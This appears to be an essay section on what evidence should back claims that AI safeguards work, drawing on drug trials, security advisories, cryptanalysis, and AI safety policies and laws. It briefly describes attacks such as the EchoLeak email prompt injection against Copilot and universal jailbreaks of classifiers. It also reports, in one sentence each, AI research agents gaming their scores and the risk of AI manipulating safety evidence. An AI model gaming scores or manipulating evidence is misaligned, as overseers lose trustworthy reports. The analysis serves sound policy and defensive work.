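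Attackers are a harder problem because, unlike a virus evolving resistance to a drug, they can study the published results and adapt. Random assignment makes two groups of current users comparable, but it doesn't show whether a filter will stop someone who spends the next month looking for a way round it. A good result for a safeguard should therefore have an expiry date, which most drug trial results don't need.

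Delays also lead to deaths in medicine. Oxford estimated that dexamethasone prevents one death for about every 25 patients who need oxygen but not a ventilator. At that rate, if hospitals had waited for peer review, about 40 more people would have died for every 1,000 such patients treated without the drug. In Davidson's sample, the median wait between preprint and journal article was 121 days.

When a regulator holds back a drug, patients still get the usual treatment, but a company that holds back a safeguard may release the model without it. If the case for release depends on the safeguard, it would make more sense to apply a medical standard of proof to releasing the model than to adding the safeguard.

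## Evidence standards in security advisories and cryptography

Security engineers often act within days on a report that a product has a flaw, without a trial or peer review. Cryptographers prefer to spend years trying to break a new encryption method before they accept a claim that it is secure. Research on AI safeguards produces both kinds of claim. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has a flaw, while a low attack success rate is meant as evidence that a safeguard works.

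### From private report to public advisory

Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and withholds the details from the public until a fix is ready or a deadline (often 90 days) passes. The vendor's engineers try to trigger the flaw themselves. If they succeed, they write a patch and publish an advisory listing the affected versions and what users should do.

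A security advisory usually includes a CVE identifier, a number from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Security tools, customers and journalists can use it to refer to the same flaw. Many large vendors issue these numbers for their own products, so an identifier doesn't show that an outsider tested anything.

Vendors also tend to give a severity score from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the score for a harmful flaw whose effects stay within one component is

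6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four numbers are higher when the attack is easier. For instance, *V* is highest if it works over the internet, and *U* is higher if the victim doesn't have to do anything.

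Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's confidential data, without an account or special conditions. The two halves of the formula give about 3.6 and 3.9, for a score of 7.5, which counts as high. If the scorer decides that the victim has to open a file first, *U* falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 6.5, which counts as medium. The score therefore depends on judgments about the attack, and the formula doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw.

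| Step | Who does it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The vendor | The flaw exists |
| CVE identifier | The vendor or another authorised body | Everyone is discussing the same flaw |
| Severity score | The vendor, sometimes a second scorer | How bad an attack would be, on stated assumptions |
| Patch | The vendor | The reported attack no longer works |
| Listing as exploited | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Somebody has used the flaw in real attacks |

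Federal agencies have to fix the flaws on CISA's list by a set date. Other organisations use the list to decide what to patch first, since attackers never use most published flaws.

### The flow of AI-found flaws

AI made software flaws much easier to find in 2026. In April, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, more than 99% of which vendors had not yet patched. The company published hashes of some of its reports on these flaws to show that it had the reports without revealing them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone can recompute it once the document is public. A match proves that the document existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but not that its contents are correct.

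Bad reports also multiplied, and someone had to read each one. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real flaw, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

The US standards agency NIST also had more entries for its vulnerability database than it could analyse. In April it stopped trying to analyse them all and gave priority to flaws under attack and flaws in software that the government uses or considers critical. For many other flaws, the vendor's score may now be the only one.

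The standard of proof has held up fairly well, because a working demonstration is equally convincing whether a person or a model wrote it. There are too few people to confirm the reports, write patches and install them.

### Why a flaw is easier to prove than a protection

A researcher can prove that a product has a flaw with one working attack, but proving that it is protected requires showing that every attack within some stated limits fails. Failed attempts rule out only the attacks that were tried. Thousands of hours of unsuccessful attempts on an earlier prototype could not settle whether Anthropic's classifiers could be beaten, but one universal jailbreak in the February 2025 contest did.

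An advisory can therefore be both quick and well supported. The same standard of evidence isn't enough for a preprint that reports a 3% attack success rate, even if the work is just as careful, because its claim is about attacks nobody has tried yet.

Some flaws are also harder to confirm than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is much harder to check because it is a modest speed-up of an attack that remains far too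 slow to run. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

Even an advisory contains one claim of protection, that the patch works. In December 2021, Log4j's developers patched a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in their logging tool, which is built into a huge number of programs. The evidence for the flaw was excellent, but the patch was incomplete, and the remaining problem got its own CVE identifier. The developers first scored this problem 3.7, then raised the score to 9.0 within days.

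### Years of public attack

Cryptographers can't test every attack, so they make designs public and invite everyone to try to break them. In 2016 NIST called for new methods that would resist quantum computers, which could in theory break much of the encryption now in use. It accepted 69 submissions in the first round. Researchers attacked one another's designs, and NIST dropped or postponed many of them before publishing its first three finished standards in August 2024.

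SIKE, one of the candidates, shows both the strength and the weakness of this process. It relied on a mathematical idea from 2011. On July 5, 2022, NIST chose it as one of four candidates for further study. Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a preprint with an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They released their code, so other researchers could confirm the result within days, and SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. When a conference published the peer-reviewed paper about nine months later, researchers already knew that the attack worked.

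The attack used a theorem from 1997, so in principle somebody could have found it before SIKE was submitted. Eleven years without a successful attack were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, perhaps because few people knew both the cryptography and the relevant mathematics. Rainbow, a signature method that had got further in the competition, had been broken earlier the same year.

The break of SIKE did little damage because SIKE never became a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real internet connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. This pairing is a good model for early use of an AI safeguard with little evidence behind it. A company can add the new filter and keep the old one, provided that together they don't block too many harmless requests.

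HAWK was also still a candidate when Anthropic's attack appeared. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Mythos Preview completed the research in about 60 hours. If AI can do that much expert work in a few days, the years a design has survived become a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tested it. Green is hopeful. In a passage Willison quoted, he argues that AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing replacements, and that the designs that survive may deserve more confidence.

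### An open review of the lattice results

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the results.

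The main result was a quantum attack whose running time, for lattices of a fixed rank, grows as

*n*^(*O*(log *n*))

where *n* measures the size of the lattice's building blocks. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. The standards use *n* = 256, and a careless reader might drop the constant hidden in the *O*, calculate 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps and conclude that a powerful quantum computer could break them. CIRG estimated that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical.

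CIRG therefore recommended continuing the move to the new standards, though it expects researchers to improve the attack. It also advised combining methods with different mathematical foundations and making it easy to replace any one of them. A day later, the security firm Trail of Bits also concluded, in Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

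Anthropic had also reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the less structured kind. CIRG counted the second result as "meaningful evidence" for the less structured systems and asked AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort they spent. Developers of AI safeguards could do the same. A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is much more useful to readers if they know how long the team tried and what methods it used.

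### The December 2026 disclosure

Two days after the lattice papers, the US government announced more serious discoveries in much less detail. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods at once. In guidance described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told them to remove several unapproved kinds of encryption, including some that websites commonly use.

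On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

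Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was "new" and "valid". According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC had learned of it from the US through classified channels. Neither government has explained publicly who tested the findings or how. The US assessed the danger together with the companies, so the official statements may not be several independent checks. If both companies found the same weakness, their separate discoveries would be a kind of replication, but they did not specify in their statement whether they had.

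Outsiders had to guess which systems were at risk. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that a common kind of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than believed. He thought RSA, an older method, might still work as a stopgap. The head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both were affected, in a post reproduced in Tsai's (2026) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, and certainly none was public.

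Official confirmation was still a reasonable basis for action, because a small group with the details can verify a claim that a flaw exists. The threat from quantum computers had also already given organisations good reason to carry out the recommended response. If the discovery had turned out to be wrong, they would have made a planned change too early.

However, Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. How quickly organisations should migrate depends on the details that the companies withheld. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The two companies that know the findings best aim to finish more than three years sooner. Their systems may be easier to change or more attractive to attackers, but a bank's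 security manager cannot tell whether to follow their schedule.

The claim that the replacements are safe has better public support. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its new standards. Soghoian takes that research to be the lattice papers rather than the secret findings. If so, outside cryptographers have read the same work and can dispute NIST's assessment.

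Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, because the patch makes the details less dangerous. But replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and it can't protect the encrypted data that, according to the NSA, adversaries already store to read later. This is a strong argument for withholding the methods but a weaker one for withholding the names of the algorithms, though a skilled team might learn where to look from a name alone. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to speak. Anthropic's lattice results had gone to outside experts before publication, and a similar group could have reviewed the secret findings and published only its conclusions. The companies could also have published hashes of their papers, as Anthropic had done for software flaws in April.

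The rules for such research may soon become stricter. On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do (republished in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). Soghoian, summarizing the report, adds that the agency had already shut down the companies' own research. The companies are strengthening their models' safeguards against helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such limits could delay criminals and hostile states, but they would also exclude some of the people whose failed attacks give others reason to trust a code.

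### Flaws in AI products

Some flaws in AI products fit the ordinary advisory process well. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

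EchoLeak was easy to classify because it involved one product and one vendor, and because private data plainly should not leave a company this way. The fix closed the route that Aim had reported, but it did not show that Copilot could resist prompt injection in general.

Many other AI flaws lack such a clear boundary. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, developers may disagree about whether it broke a rule, and the CVSS formula has no term for harm to someone who follows the advice. A guardrail that misses most attacks may not get an identifier, as with Meta's first Prompt Guard.

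Chance also makes these flaws harder to confirm. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2% of attempts. A vendor that tries it ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report, but at a million attempts a day the jailbreak would succeed about 20,000 times. If the vendor has also updated the model since the report, a failed attempt could mean that the flaw is gone, is rare or never existed.

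In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI systems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Standard forms would record, among other things, which version of a system has the flaw, how common it is and which policy it violates. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of harms, not only security faults, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, a researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers may be breaking its terms of use and risks losing their account.

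Their third proposal was shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Jailbreaks often work on models from several companies, so a private report to one company can leave the others' users exposed. A coordinating centre could warn all the companies, but it would have to decide which developers to trust with working attacks, including those who release models that anyone can download. It would also need staff to sort the reports, and curl's experience suggests that many would be bad.

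Even a complete public register of AI flaws would be little help in judging which safeguard is strongest. A product with two entries may be well protected, or few people may have tested it.

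## What laws and company policies require as evidence

An AI company doesn't have to convince anyone that a safeguard works before adding it to a product, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator before selling a drug. The closest equivalent to drug approval applies to the release of the most capable models. The developer may first have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and its safeguards are usually a large part of the explanation. These requirements come from the companies' own policies, a European code, a Californian law and an agreement with the White House.

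### Company frameworks

The evaluation group METR compared the published safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of them, the company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has them. All 12 include safeguards for deployed models, but only nine include conditions for holding back a release. The frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

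Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, narrowed the security standard for such models by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

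The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons. The argument would probably include a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

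Anthropic's firmer promise is to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A method first described in a preprint has become the minimum standard in a company policy. But the policy doesn't define how to measure robustness. Anthropic could compare two systems by the share of old attacks each one blocks or by the hours red-teamers need to beat them, and the two measures might rank the systems differently.

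Anthropic presents its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

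The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version also omits so much that readers can't properly assess the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done. A heavily redacted report on such a model would therefore now need an outside reviewer.

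Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report and may publish their criticism if they leave out confidential details. About once a year, an outside party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked. Anthropic's policy sets no penalty for a safeguard that fails, though the company promises to report noteworthy changes in its protections.

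METR's comparison quotes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Under it, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. Outsiders test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and can find good testers.

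In the same comparison, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before a model that reaches a critical capability level can be generally released. An internal body decides whether the case is adequate. Neither company's framework sets a maximum attack success rate. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on numerical benchmarks.

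### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

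Signatories must define "measurable" levels of risk and, by the time they release a model, give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must also test whether people can get round the model's safeguards. Qualified outsiders must be allowed to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators.

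The developer judges its own evidence first, and the AI Office can then challenge it. If a safeguard proves too weak to support the argument, the developer has to update the report and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

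California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company, so the company largely chooses the standard it has to meet. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy probably becomes enforceable in California only if the company repeats it in that document.

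When a large developer releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can say so and still comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The rules for large developers apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum European fine for a company of that size would be at least 15 times as high.

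Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. But the definition mostly covers cases where someone has already been harmed. If researchers found a universal jailbreak and nobody misused it, the company apparently would not have to tell the state that its safeguard had failed.

California's law requires little, partly by design. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies choose their safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate, because otherwise officials would have little choice but to trust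 what companies tell them.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for controls on models during training and deployment, and for an internal team to check those controls, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

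In December the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore be in place a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

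The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm might audit controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may audit, but she is right about the gap. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are more specific than anything in the accord.

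An auditor's expertise matters as much as their independence. Someone trained in financial or security audits can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but testing whether a filter withstands an expert attacker requires people who can attack it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Technical testing can also improve a safeguard after deployment. For example, in October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI extended that monitoring.

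Desai cites one new service that combines an ordinary audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could set one standard for all auditors, but its members would include the companies it tests.

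### What the rules require

The table shows whether each source requires the checks that researchers use to test a finding. The last column covers access for outsiders who want to test the model or its safeguards.

| Source | Peer review | Replication | Adaptive testing | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No | No | Red-teaming and bug bounties planned, no pass mark | Through bug bounties; outside review of reports in set cases |
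| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | No | No | Safeguards must be robust, method left open | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | No | No | Safeguards must be robust, method left open | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No, but evaluations should be reproducible | Yes, in substance | Yes, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No, but the developer must disclose any outside role |
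| White House accord | No | No | Not specified | Yes, but of undefined depth |

A developer could comply with all six while relying on a preprint that no outsider had reviewed or replicated. The lack of a peer review requirement is probably not a serious weakness, since reviewers rarely run the code. The lack of clear rules on adaptive testing is more serious. Only the EU Code comes close to an adaptive testing requirement that an authority can enforce with a penalty.

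The six rules also cover a narrow range of products. They concern highly capable models and mainly severe risks, so they would not have applied to the failed text detectors or to Glaze. They do not require an ordinary company to test an open-source guardrail before relying on it. When Workado exaggerated the accuracy of its detector, the FTC acted under general consumer-protection law, and only after the product was on sale.

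### Safety cases and evidence from preprints

Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this chatbot will not help more than ten people a year to make poison", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that some AI developers had begun documenting their safeguard tests in a similar way, and that some were trying to estimate the remaining risk from the results.

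A simple version for the invented poison filter might assume that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt. The filter misses 3% of attempts, and staff who review conversations stop 80% of those in time. The expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 6

which is below the limit of ten. But the 3% comes from a preprint's static test. The case therefore needs another claim, that real attackers will do no better than the attacks in that test, and the preprint doesn't support it. With the 55% from the adaptive test, the result would be 110 successes. If the attacks that fool the filter also tend to fool the staff, who then stop only 40% of them, it would be 330.

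Neither peer review nor a perfect reproduction of the static test would fix this argument, because the 3% was correct for what the team measured. A good safety case states the missing claim openly instead of just citing the preprint, so readers can see which test to demand next. Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 had a similar structure, with two preprints as part of the evidence and further tests to connect them to the product.

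The developer still chooses which evidence to include, a weakness that Redwood Research also saw in OpenAI's account of its training accident. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments and could manipulate the evidence. This concern is plausible because Anthropic's own research agents had already tried to game their scores.

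### Stricter requirements

In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that AI research appears too quickly and with too few checks for policymakers to tell which findings are reliable. The number of papers in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research. They want researchers to register experiments in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results, and they want governments to demand these standards.

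Their best evidence comes from other fields. In a cancer biology project, researchers set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. They completed 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the originals. If the benefit of an AI filter shrank as much, a filter reported to cut the attack success rate from 60% to 5% would cut it only to about 52%. Nobody has shown that effects reported in AI safety research shrink like this, and the 30 jailbreaks that AI agents rebuilt did not show such a drop on average.

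Larger samples would be the easiest of these changes in many cases, because most AI experiments don't need human volunteers. A team that can pay for the computing can run a model again with a different random starting point.

Strict rules can also make safety work worse. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt some of the old requirements "were distorting our safety efforts". He was defending his own changes, but there are examples of the problem in Anthropic's policy history. The first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Another rule required a safety margin that the company's methods could not reliably measure.

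A rule can also keep a bad test in use. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, though waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. If a 2023 law had required companies to count successful jailbreaks by searching for refusal phrases, they might still be using a method that ranked jailbreaks in almost the reverse of the correct order. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that advance registration can lengthen projects, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers.

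None of the six sources prevents a company from adding a filter today, which limits the risk that stricter evidence requirements would delay useful safeguards. The sources' requirements apply to a developer's overall controls or its case for releasing a model. Requiring stronger evidence before release would mainly delay the model. People who would have used it would lose out, but current users would be no less protected.

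The objection about paperwork is stronger, and the answer to it depends on what a rule requires. A yearly review of procedures can produce a long report even if no one has tried to attack the safeguard. A short adaptive test by outsiders would give readers more information, if the company had to publish the results and how much effort the testers put in. Anthropic already collects much of this in its bug bounties, so publishing it at each release would add little burden.
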